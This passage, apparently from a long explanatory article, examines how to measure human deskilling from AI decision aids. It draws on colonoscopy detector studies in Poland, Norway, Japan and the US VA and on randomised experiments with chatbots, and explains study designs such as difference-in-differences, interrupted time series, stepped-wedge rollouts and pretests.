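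The study was too small to judge any individual doctor. The average doctor did 42 unaided examinations before and 34 after, so the margin of error on the change in that doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) was about 20 points either way. A doctor whose rate dropped from 30% to 15% might have been just as skilled as before. Rajiv Bhuta, an American gastroenterologist, told The Hospitalist that in such a small sample "my own ADR may vary by 8% or more by random chance". At the earlier pace, each doctor would have needed almost five years to reach 820 examinations for the baseline alone. A hospital could assess individual doctors better by testing them on recorded video with many polyps.

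The formula also treats examinations as independent, although the same doctor did dozens of them. Zhou notes that the researchers' model included a random effect for each doctor. Such a term usually accounts for some doctors having higher rates than others throughout, but not for the detector affecting each doctor differently. If the true changes had a standard deviation of 8 points across the 19 doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall would run from nearly zero to about 12 points. To reduce that uncertainty, the researchers would need more doctors, not just more examinations by the same ones.

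Budzyń and fellow researcher Marcin Romańczyk found it notable that the rate fell in every centre, and most where it had started highest. Regression to the mean would produce the second pattern even if the detector had no effect. With about 200 baseline examinations per centre, chance could easily move a centre's rate by 6 points. The fall in all four centres makes a purely local cause, such as one clinic's new schedule, less likely, but it does not rule out season or other factors the centres shared.

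### The authors' reply and the Norwegian result

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and the small number of aided examinations supports that doubt. The study included 734, an average of 39 per doctor, so a doctor halfway through the period would have done only about 20. The doctors may have used the detector in other examinations too, but this is still little exposure for people who have performed thousands of procedures. A change of habit seems more plausible than forgetting what a polyp looks like. A doctor who has come to expect a green box may search less actively when no box will appear.

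That would still matter to patients. If a detector breaks down for a day, a doctor who is waiting for its prompts will miss polyps even if their underlying skill is intact.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied to several critics in the same issue as the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, who had proposed skill reallocation as an explanation. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for well-designed trials to establish "whether this effect is genuine", taking into account how skills change over time anyway. Budzyń and Romańczyk had been less cautious when the paper appeared, telling The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". The reply describes the evidence better, because the study gives hospitals good reason to monitor unaided detection but doesn't show that a detector will reduce it.

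The three also agreed with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the problem could be worse than the study suggests. The adenoma detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, a different kind of polyp that can also turn into cancer. These lesions take more mental effort to spot, so the three think a loss of vigilance might affect their detection more, though nobody has tested this.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent because a prospective trial found no loss of skill. The Polish and Norwegian results may conflict less than they appear. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for unaided detection after the detector's removal was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%,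 nearly as large as the Polish fall. The difference between 0.93 and the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 could be due to chance.

The size of the Norwegian trial explains much of this uncertainty. Pedersen and colleagues planned on 688 examinations per phase in each of their two experience groups, to detect a five-point rise with 80% power. The formula above gives about 1,370 per phase, which is the two groups combined. Either group alone would have had only about an even chance of detecting such a rise.

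Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without the detector, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the detector is gone. If so, both results could be right, and a hospital's results would depend on whether it tested its doctors during regular use or after a break. It should choose the timing to match the situation it is worried about. If that is a sudden breakdown, it should test doctors while they are still using the detector regularly.

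### Changes that build up over longer periods

The Polish study lasted only six months and involved a small, experienced group of doctors. An organisation that follows its staff for two or three years will face further confounders, including staff turnover. Suppose 15 of an intelligence section's 20 analysts average 74 on unaided work, and the other five average 82. The army posts those five elsewhere and replaces them with newcomers who average 58. The section's average falls from 76 to 70, although no analyst has got worse.

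Comparing only the 15 who stayed removes this error but can introduce another if the tool most affected the people who left, for example because they disliked relying on it or their performance had slipped. The section should record why people leave and, if it can, test them unaided before they go.

Software updates can change how people use a tool. Suppose the section's first target detector makes so many mistakes that analysts check every box carefully, which keeps them in practice. Six months later the developer releases a much better version, and they stop checking. A retest at the end of the year will combine the effects of both versions. If the average score has hardly changed, the section may conclude that the detector is harmless just as skills are starting to fade.

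An update can also affect the unaided condition. If the new version sharpens every photograph on the screen, even with the detector switched off, analysts will find more vehicles without becoming more skilled. The section should log the date and contents of each update and keep a copy of the old viewing software for tests.

Procedures often change at the same time as tools, because managers reorganise the work around them. For example, an insurance office might give its claims handlers an AI system to draft decisions and, in the same month, tell supervisors to approve every large payment. Handlers may then take less care over large claims because they know a supervisor will check them. If they let more bad claims through when the system goes down, the office might blame the AI rather than the approval rule. The office could distinguish the two effects by introducing the rule a few months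 before the AI system and taking the baseline once handlers were used to it.

A change in scoring rules can make performance appear to decline. Suppose an army counts a reconnaissance report as accurate if it places an enemy vehicle within 200 metres of its true position, and later tightens the limit to 100 metres. In both years, 80 of every 100 unaided reports are within 200 metres and 60 are within 100. Recorded accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, although the scouts are as good as before. Similarly, a hospital's detection rate would rise if it began to count serrated lesions, even if its doctors were no better at finding them. The army can re-mark the old reports under the new rule only if it kept their coordinates, not just a record of which reports passed.

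## Comparison groups, staggered introduction and AI-off periods

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the four Polish centres introduced the detector, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme until December. According to Budzyń and colleagues, this let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and was the main reason the number of examinations almost doubled. They list it as a possible confounder. Other Polish clinics presumably faced the same suspension, so if the researchers had followed some clinics without a detector, they could have seen whether detection fell there too.

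In field studies, researchers try to estimate a counterfactual: the results the same people would have had in the same months without the tool. They can't observe this, so they have to use an observable substitute.

### A concurrent group without AI

The simplest substitute is a group of similar people who work without AI over the same months. A bad flu season or a new national policy affects both groups, so it should not affect the difference between them. The comparison is fair only if the groups would have performed equally well if nobody had received the tool. Workplace comparisons often fail this condition because managers give a new tool to their keenest or busiest unit. The comparison can also fail later, for instance when an analyst without access asks a colleague to run a photograph through the software.

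When an organisation can't afford a decision aid for every site, allocating it at random can make a fair comparison possible. According to a trial summary on MedPath, the US Veterans Health Administration bought more than 100 polyp detectors in late 2022 but couldn't afford them for every hospital, so it allocated them to randomly selected medical centres. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 facilities that received detectors with 97 that did not.

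Some of the doctors had found adenomas in fewer than 40% of examinations before the detectors arrived. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, 55% of these doctors at facilities with detectors later reached 40%, compared with 20% at the other facilities. Attributing the whole 55% to the detector would therefore overstate its effect, since some of these doctors improved without it, probably in part through regression to the mean.

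### Difference-in-differences

Groups often start at different levels, and then their later scores are a poor guide to what the tool did. The difference-in-differences method compares the changes in their scores instead. In this invented example, all the scores are unaided, so the units with AI switch it off for the second test:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with AI | 80 | 74 | −6 |
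| Units without AI | 80 | 77 | −3 |
| **Difference** | 0 | −3 | **−3** |

In a before-and-after comparison, the tool would appear to have caused a loss of 6 points. But the units without AI lost 3 points, perhaps because the second form of the test was harder, so the estimated effect of the tool is −3. The estimate would still be −3 if the units without AI had started at 70 and fallen to 67, although the units with AI would then have scored higher both times.

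The method depends on an assumption called parallel trends: without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount. When they would not have,

estimate = true effect + (change the AI units would have had anyway − change in the other units).

The observed scores in the next table are always the ones above, so the estimate is always −3. Only the unobservable score changes.

| What the AI units would have scored without the tool | True effect | Error in the estimate |
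|---|---|---|
| 77 | −3 | 0 |
| 75 | −1 | −2 |
| 73 | +1 | −4 |
| 80 | −6 | +3 |

The second row could happen if an army gave the tool first to units whose workload was growing, since their scores would have fallen by 5 points anyway. In the third row, the tool improved people's unaided skill, but the method makes it look harmful. The last row could happen if the army moved its best instructors out of the units without AI. Those units would then have lost 3 points for a reason that didn't apply to the others, and the estimate would show only half of the tool's damage.

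An extra, earlier baseline can expose some of these errors. Suppose that a year before the baseline, the units that later received AI had averaged 82 and the others 80. The first group would already have been losing 2 points a year relative to the second, and if that trend continued, the tool's effect would be about −1. Matching past trends are reassuring, but they can't rule out something new, such as a change of commander in the month the tool was introduced.

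The result can also depend on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose detection falls from 40% to 30% in clinics without AI and from 20% to 14% in clinics with it. The clinics with AI lost less in percentage points (6 against 10) but more as a proportion of their starting rate (30% against 25%). The odds of detection fell by almost the same proportion in both groups. No calculation can settle which scale is right, so it is safer to choose groups that start at similar levels.

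VA facilities with and without AI detectors started with similar adenoma detection rates. The rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with detectors and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without. The difference-in-differences estimate is 4.2 − (−0.7), or 4.9 percentage points. The estimate compares facilities by whether a detector was available, because the VA had no record of which examinations used one. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on doctors' own skill remains undetermined.

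To measure that effect, the VA could have switched the detectors off for a few weeks at some facilities and compared their results with those of the control facilities in the same weeks. This will soon be impossible, if it isn't already, because the control facilities are getting detectors too. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the VA had used the study's results to decide to buy detectors for all its facilities. The VA still has baseline records of 71,594 examinations from before the first detectors arrived.

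### Interrupted time series

When everyone gets the tool at once, an organisation can use people's own earlier trend as the counterfactual. An interrupted time series needs many measurements before and after deployment. Researchers fit a line to the early ones, extend it, and see how far the later scores depart from it. Here a unit tests its analysts unaided every quarter and introduces a tool at the start of the fifth:

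| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided score | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Earlier trend continued | | | | | 74 | 75 | 76 | 77 |
| **Difference** | | | | | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

The average score rose from 71.5 to 72, so a simple comparison suggests that the analysts improved slightly. Against the earlier trend, they fell behind by 2 points at once and by another point each quarter. Researchers usually estimate both parts with

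score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*D*(*t* − 5),

where *t* is the quarter and *D* is 0 before deployment and 1 afterwards. The trend before deployment is *b*₁, the immediate jump is *b*₂ and the change in the trend is *b*₃, which here are 1, −2 and −1. The split is useful because a sudden drop suggests a change in attention or working conditions, while a gradual one is more like the loss of a skill.

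The estimate is right only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else happened at the same time. If these analysts were still learning the job, their scores might have levelled off at about 73 without any tool. The second condition can also fail, as it did with the Polish screening suspension, which came only weeks after a detector was introduced. Even years of earlier records would not have separated the effects of the two. A second series from people without the tool helps with both problems.

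### Staggered introduction in random order

An organisation that plans to give everyone the tool can still have a temporary comparison group if it introduces the tool to one unit after another. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design if the order is random. Each unit can be compared with its own baseline, and the units still waiting show how performance is changing without the tool. Because the units get the tool in different months, its effect is easier to distinguish from that of an outside event that affects them all in the same month.

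The units must keep to the random order, and those still waiting must not change because of the tool. Both conditions are hard to maintain, because a commander with an urgent mission will want the tool early, and staff who know the software is coming may stop practising or start using a chatbot in the meantime. When there are few units, chance can also make the early ones differ from the later ones. If four units start one at a time, there are only 24 possible orders, so even the most striking pattern would have a 1 in 24 chance of appearing if the tool did nothing.

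Gradual deskilling creates a subtler problem. Suppose that analysts lose 3 points in each year of use and that nothing else affects their scores:

| | Start | End of year 1 | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit E, tool from the start of year 1 | 80 | 77 | 74 |
| Unit F, tool from the start of year 2 | 80 | 80 | 77 |

In the first year, Unit E loses 3 points while Unit F loses none, which gives the correct effect of −3. In the second year, both lose 3 points. An analyst who uses Unit E as the comparison group for Unit F will conclude that the tool had no effect that year, and averaging the two years gives −1.5. Comparing each unit only with units that have not yet started avoids this error. It leaves no comparison once the last unit has the tool, so the organisation must decide how long it is willing to make people wait. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues,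 2026) points out that no randomised trial has yet followed abilities such as judgement over the years in which they usually develop. A rollout that finishes in six months is also too short to do this.

### What the Japanese and Norwegian studies add

In a Japanese study, the concurrent group without AI consisted of patients rather than doctors. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre that installed polyp detectors in half of its examination rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre divided patients equally between the rooms. From 18,962 patients, the researchers selected 2,356 examined with a detector and 2,356 examined without one by propensity score matching, which pairs patients whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to be in either group. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*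 (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

Okumura and colleagues tracked adenoma detection with a cumulative sum. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each examination in which the doctor finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to a running total, and every other examination subtracts 0.25. The total rises when the detection rate is above the target and falls when it is below. In examinations without AI, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before AI was introduced improved further, and the other doctors showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

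Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that cancers made up 1.8% of the findings without AI and 0.7% with it. High-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. They suggested that the detector might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group gave the numbers behind these percentages: 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without AI, and 72 and 16 with it. Since both groups had 2,356 patients, the percentages appear to be shares of all the growths that doctors found, not of patients. A detector that finds many more small polyps will lower the share of serious growths even if doctors find the same number of serious ones. This accounts for most of the gap in high-grade adenomas but not the gap in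 cancers, although chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 about 4% of the time.

Okumura's group thinks unrecorded differences between the patients are a more likely explanation, because the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across and a doctor should see growths of that size without help. This is plausible, but it also weakens the study's main result. Unaided detection could have held steady while skill declined if the matching left sicker patients in the rooms without AI and that imbalance grew over the three years.

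Pedersen and colleagues object that over a period as long as three years, doctors may get better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI. Level performance could therefore reflect ordinary learning offsetting some deskilling, and the study had no comparison group of doctors without the detector to show how much learning to expect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the favourable editorial mentioned earlier, acknowledges that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the detector on its team.

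The Norwegian trial, which Pedersen and colleagues planned in advance, also compared each doctor only with their own earlier work. For the less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies at the start, an average of 17 months separated the phase before the detector was introduced from the phase after it was removed. If these doctors would normally have improved in that time, their unaided detection, which stayed roughly the same, could be lower than it would have been without the detector. How much improvement to expect is uncertain, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies.

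| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom 7 less experienced |
| Time covered | 6 months | 3 years | 3½ years |
| Later unaided work | While doctors also used AI | While doctors also used AI | After AI was gone |
| Main measure | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Doctors who never had AI | None | None | None |
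| Unaided detection | Fell | Did not decline | No clear change |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differed because deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. This explanation fits the results from Norway and Poland but not those from Japan, where doctors also alternated between working with and without a detector and their unaided detection did not fall. Three years of learning in Japan might have offset a loss that six months in Poland was too short to offset.

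The choice of measure may also matter, because the Norwegian one excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which careless searching is most likely to miss. The experienced Norwegian doctors also seem to have benefited little from the tool. Their detection rate while using it was 26.7%, slightly lower than before, and some doctors in the trial found its sound disturbing. People who largely ignore a detector have little chance to become dependent on it. The screening suspension, which did not occur in the other studies, may also have contributed to the Polish fall.

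### Contaminated controls

In Poland and Japan, the examinations without AI were a control group for judging the detector, but the doctors doing them also used it. Using a detector one day may change how a doctor searches the next day without it. Researchers call such a comparison contaminated, because the tool has affected the people who are supposed to show what happens without it.

This is the basis for Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion, mentioned earlier, that randomised trials have made AI look better than it is. Their own figures illustrate it. After deployment, the detection rate was 25.3% with the detector and 22.4% without, an apparent benefit of 2.9 points. But it had been 28.4% before, so

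25.3 − 22.4 = (25.3 − 28.4) + (28.4 − 22.4),

or 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0. On this reading, the detector seems to help only because the doctors' unaided work got worse. Mori said that the results "pose an interesting question" about the earlier trials, according to Healthcare in Europe.

The argument holds only if the doctors would have kept finding adenomas in 28.4% of examinations without the detector. If the different patients or the busier schedule would have lowered the rate to 22.4% anyway, the benefit of 2.9 points is real. Contamination can also have the opposite effect, making AI look less useful than it is. Okumura's group thinks its doctors may have learned from the detector and applied this in the other rooms.

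The VA study is a better test because its control facilities didn't have the detectors. Detection still improved by 4.9 points relative to those facilities, so deskilled control groups can't fully explain the benefit in earlier trials. They might explain part of it, since the average gain was 8.1 points in a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. But the VA's doctors didn't use their detectors in every examination, which could also explain the smaller gain. Researchers could use existing data to check whether doctors' unaided detection fell as each trial went on.

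Deskilling researchers are interested in the contaminated examinations because they show how people who regularly use AI perform without it. But these examinations can't also serve as the comparison, which has to come from a baseline, from people who never had the tool, or preferably from both.

### AI-off periods and answers recorded before the advice

Once a tool is in use, an organisation can measure unaided work by switching the tool off for a time or by asking people for their own answer before they see its advice.

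An organisation can also use the AI-off practice that van de Sande and colleagues recommend, and that Levartovsky and Kopylov want for trainees, to measure unaided performance if it fixes the dates in advance. In the Polish centres, the processor switched itself on or off according to the date, so doctors could not save difficult patients for days with AI. An AI-off period tests the whole job, including where people look and how long they stay alert, under conditions much like those of a planned outage. It doesn't reproduce a surprise failure, because people who know the detector is off may take extra care.

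The main drawback of AI-off periods is worse results while the tool is off. If a detector raises the adenoma detection rate by 4.9 percentage points, as in the VA, then during the 820 or so unaided examinations needed to detect a six-point fall, doctors would find no adenomas in about 40 patients in whom they would have found at least one with the tool. Many of those adenomas would be small, but a hospital with a very effective tool might reasonably prefer to test its doctors on recorded video. Frequent AI-off periods also help to maintain skill, so their results can't show what would happen to staff who never practised without the tool.

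If people answer before they see the advice, their unaided performance can be measured without withholding it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a study in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets began with five practice trials, without time pressure, to establish a personal baseline. They then did ten more trials, with seven or ten seconds to answer each. In most of these, after answering, they saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

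The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public. They were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, which is close to guessing. The researchers used the practice scores to check whether skill explained the difference in switching, and a clear gap remained after they adjusted for it. But five practice trials are very few for judging one person.

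Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. But the analysis covers about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice, so this figure seems to include trials where the person's first answer already matched the advice. An organisation using the method should count only trials where the first answer differed from the advice.

Recording an analyst's answers both before and after the tool gives its advice shows how the tool changes each decision. Suppose the analyst's first answers are right in 70 of 100 cases, and the advice leads the analyst to correct 16 mistakes and abandon 4 right answers. The final score is 70 + 16 − 4, or 82. An AI-off period would require different cases, so it could not reveal the 4 right answers that the analyst abandoned because of the advice.

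However, the first answer is not fully unaided, because the analyst knows that advice is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected help from AI. The method also suits separate judgements better than continuous work. A doctor can't stop the camera to record an opinion before each green box appears. If an analyst sees only the photographs that Maven has selected, the method can't measure whether they could have found those photographs themselves.

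Asking people for their own answer before showing them the tool's advice also takes time, since they must do the whole task before the tool can save them any work. If a photograph takes 60 seconds alone and 20 with the tool, asking for a first answer every time removes the time saving. Asking in a random 5% of cases would raise the average only to about 22 seconds. Letting people decide when to see the advice is not a good alternative, because the cases they handle alone may be the ones they find easy. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who had that choice used the tool in 34% of trials.

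Neither method can replace a baseline, because both normally begin once people are already using the tool. Early results are a poor substitute because people know from the start that advice is available, and they can change how they work within days.

A better approach is to run the software for a few weeks before deployment, storing its advice without showing it to people as they do their ordinary work. Their answers give a baseline from real cases, and the stored advice shows which of those cases the tool would have got wrong.

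## What randomised experiments show when AI is taken away

An experiment that randomly assigns a tool can estimate the tool's average effect without bias, even with no baseline. For example, a researcher could toss a coin for each of 200 analysts, give the tool to those who get heads, and test everyone unaided a month later.

The airline pilots from the two fleets might have differed from the start. Assigning analysts to groups by coin flip makes the starting difference between the groups zero on average, because each analyst is equally likely to land in either group, whatever their talent, diligence or liking for chatbots. Chance will still leave some difference in any one experiment, but the confidence interval accounts for that.

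Randomised experiments that take the AI away measure how earlier use of the tool affected people's unaided performance. If the tool group scores lower than the others, its members may have lost skill or may only have learned less. Telling these apart requires measuring people's skill before they use the tool, or testing a skill so new that nobody could already have had it.

### What a pretest adds

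Researchers call a baseline taken just before an experiment a pretest. Its main benefit is precision. If the pretest has a correlation of *r* with the final score, it accounts for a share *r*² of the variation in final scores and leaves 1 − *r*². The number of people needed shrinks in the same proportion. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls to 1 − 0.49, or 51%, of what it would have been. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

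*n* = 15.7 × (1 − *r*²) / *d*².

These are the results for an effect of 0.3:

| Correlation of pretest with final score | People per group, using the pretest to predict the final score | People per group, subtracting the pretest from the final score |
|---|---|---|
| No pretest | 174 | – |
| 0.3 | 159 | 244 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 174 |
| 0.7 | 89 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 35 |

Subtracting a pretest score that correlates only weakly with the posttest is worse than ignoring the pretest, for the same reason that comparing someone with their own noisy ANAM baseline can be worse than comparing them with a norm.

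A pretest also shows whether the people who finished the study in each randomised group began with similar skill, and whether the effect depends on starting skill. A tool might lower strong analysts' scores by 6 points and raise weak analysts' scores by 2, which would look like a loss of 2 for everybody without a pretest. Regression to the mean doesn't bias this comparison, because strong starters in both randomised groups regress equally.

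The drawback is that a pretest can change how people behave. Someone who has just struggled through ten problems alone may guess that another test is coming and pay more attention to the AI's explanations. The experiment would then underestimate the harm to ordinary users, who get no such warning. The Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, detects this by also assigning the pretest at random. The scores here are invented:

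| | With AI | Without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 70 | 74 | −4 |
| No pretest | 64 | 72 | −8 |

Here the pretest halves the harm. It also raises the score of people without AI by 2 points, which is an ordinary practice effect. The design needs a large sample because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

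### How exclusions can imitate a loss of skill

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments, two of which included a pretest. In the one without a pretest, 354 people from a recruitment website attempted 12 fraction problems, and about half of the participants had a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

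However, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people with the chatbot could pass that check by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. An equally strict rule would have removed about 44 more people from the AI group. If those 44 had solved none of the test problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged 75%, and there would be no gap. That is the worst case, but the first experiment does not rule it out.

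Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time everyone began with three easy fraction problems, and the researchers excluded anyone who solved none. This removed similar shares of the AI group (12%) and the control group (13%). The gap in unaided performance shrank to 6 percentage points, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the figures were 78% and 85%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, they were 76% and 89%.

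The effect was −17 points in the fraction experiment without a pretest and −6 in the one with a pretest. Unlike in a four-group design, the pretest was not assigned at random, and the second experiment also differed in other ways. For example, its control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples and disappeared before the test. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the reduction in the effect came from fairer exclusions and how much from the pretest itself.

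Lower scores also may not mean lower ability. People could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. The AI group skipped more of the test problems than the control group in all three experiments: 20% against 11%, 10% against 7%, and 8% against 1%. If people could have solved everything they skipped, skipping would explain about half of the score gap in each experiment. Memory may explain a little more, because one of the three fraction problems in the test had already appeared during practice. The control group had worked it out themselves, while many in the AI group had probably copied the answer.

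### When people choose how much help to take

Random assignment supports a fair comparison only between the groups the researchers formed. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had not used it solved 89%. The control group, which had no chatbot, solved 77%. Ignoring a chatbot can hardly teach people more about fractions than not having one, so most of the 12-point difference between those who ignored it and the control group must come from the kind of people who chose to ignore it.

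The pretest showed almost no sign of this. The non-users had averaged about 78% on it and the control group about 76%. Its three easy questions were too crude to show how the two groups differed, so adjusting for pretest scores would not have removed the bias.

The same pitfall appears in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), which analysed results from 124 graduates solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order using five clues, and a correct solution earned one point. Participants worked unaided for about 8 minutes, then were randomly assigned to work for 20 minutes either without AI or with a simulated assistant that revealed the correct position of one object per request. Each request lost them 0.1 points in one AI group and 0.18 in the other. Finally, everyone worked unaided again.

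In that last phase, people who had requested help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, 11% fewer than the 3.86 placed by people who had not requested it. This difference may not be an effect of AI, because people chose whether to request help, and those who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask. The 75 people who made no requests also seem to include the 42 who had no AI to ask, since otherwise just seven people would have made all of the roughly 400 requests.

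The baseline partly addresses this problem. The published averages imply that the people who later asked for help started at about 2.07 objects per minute and the others at 2.03, so those who asked were not weaker at the start. They may still have been slower to learn. Some objects had markings that hinted at their position, and anyone who missed these during the 20 minutes would have needed more help then and scored lower afterwards.

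The randomised price offers a fairer comparison, as long as it includes everyone in each condition, whether or not they asked for help:

| Condition | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 |
| Expensive AI | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap AI | 6.67 | 1.32 |

We would expect this order if easy help slows learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference of 0.63 between no AI and cheap AI has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.6. People in the cheap AI condition ended up slower than the others but no less accurate.

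This comparison estimates the effect of offering cheap help, not of using it. To estimate the effect of using it, one could divide the difference in gains between the two AI conditions by the difference in requests, which gives a loss of about 0.1 objects per minute for each request. That is valid only if the price affected learning solely through the number of requests, and a higher price might also make people think longer before asking. The difference in requests is also so uncertain that the ratio could be far off.

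Measuring how much worse people do once AI is taken away does not show which way of using it is best. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. But participants chose how long to think, and the researchers treat the link with improvement as an association rather than an effect.

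### Feedback on how people use AI

Researchers can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning something that changes how people use the tool. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise ten fraction problems with a chatbot and then solve six without AI. The chatbot gave hints by default and a full answer only on request. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note on how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their own practice and what to watch for next. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had used more help, and another group got both the note and this scoring rule.

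| Condition | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

People who used AI with feedback scored about as well as those who had practised without AI. The experiment did not establish that AI without feedback did any harm, so it does not show that feedback repaired any. The 3-point gap between the no-AI and AI-only groups has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is compatible both with no effect and with the 6-point loss in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues. Maier and colleagues suggest that their chatbot did less harm because people had to ask for full answers, which fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did.

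The two groups that got feedback had 1.51 times the odds of a correct answer compared with the two AI groups that did not (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). This result passed the planned one-sided test but would narrowly fail a two-sided one. Some of the difference comes from the low score of the reward-only group, which may be partly due to chance differences in who was assigned to it. A pretest of fraction skill would have helped to check this. If its scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final test, it would also have cut the required sample from 695 to about 355.

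### Losing a skill or failing to learn one

The adults in the fraction experiments had learned fractions at school, so those results come closest to showing a loss of existing skill. But the control group practised while the AI group copied answers, and much of the difference may be because practice refreshed the control group's skills. In the puzzle study, all three groups improved, and the groups with AI may simply have improved less.

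Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that software developers learned less about a new programming library when they could use AI. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could consult a chatbot. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is 15% of the marks, though the paper reports 17%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The chatbot group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

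Shen and Tamkin timed participants on a short warm-up in ordinary Python without AI, rather than pretesting them on Trio, where almost everyone would have scored near zero. Adjusting for warm-up time changed the estimated effect only from 0.738 to 0.725 standard deviations, so a chance difference in general coding speed does not explain the result.

In a pilot, 35% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. An organisation that runs such a trial with its own staff can expect its control group to be tempted too.

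Quiz scores also varied with how the developers used the chatbot. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and the four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) rightly treats this contrast as descriptive, because the developers chose their own approach.

A larger experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found no difference in learning. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes how each consultant did two of three data-science tasks outside their normal skills, with up to 90 minutes for each. A random half had ChatGPT and training in how to use it, while the others learned to use Google and programming websites. The ChatGPT group scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher on the three tasks. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did about equally well.

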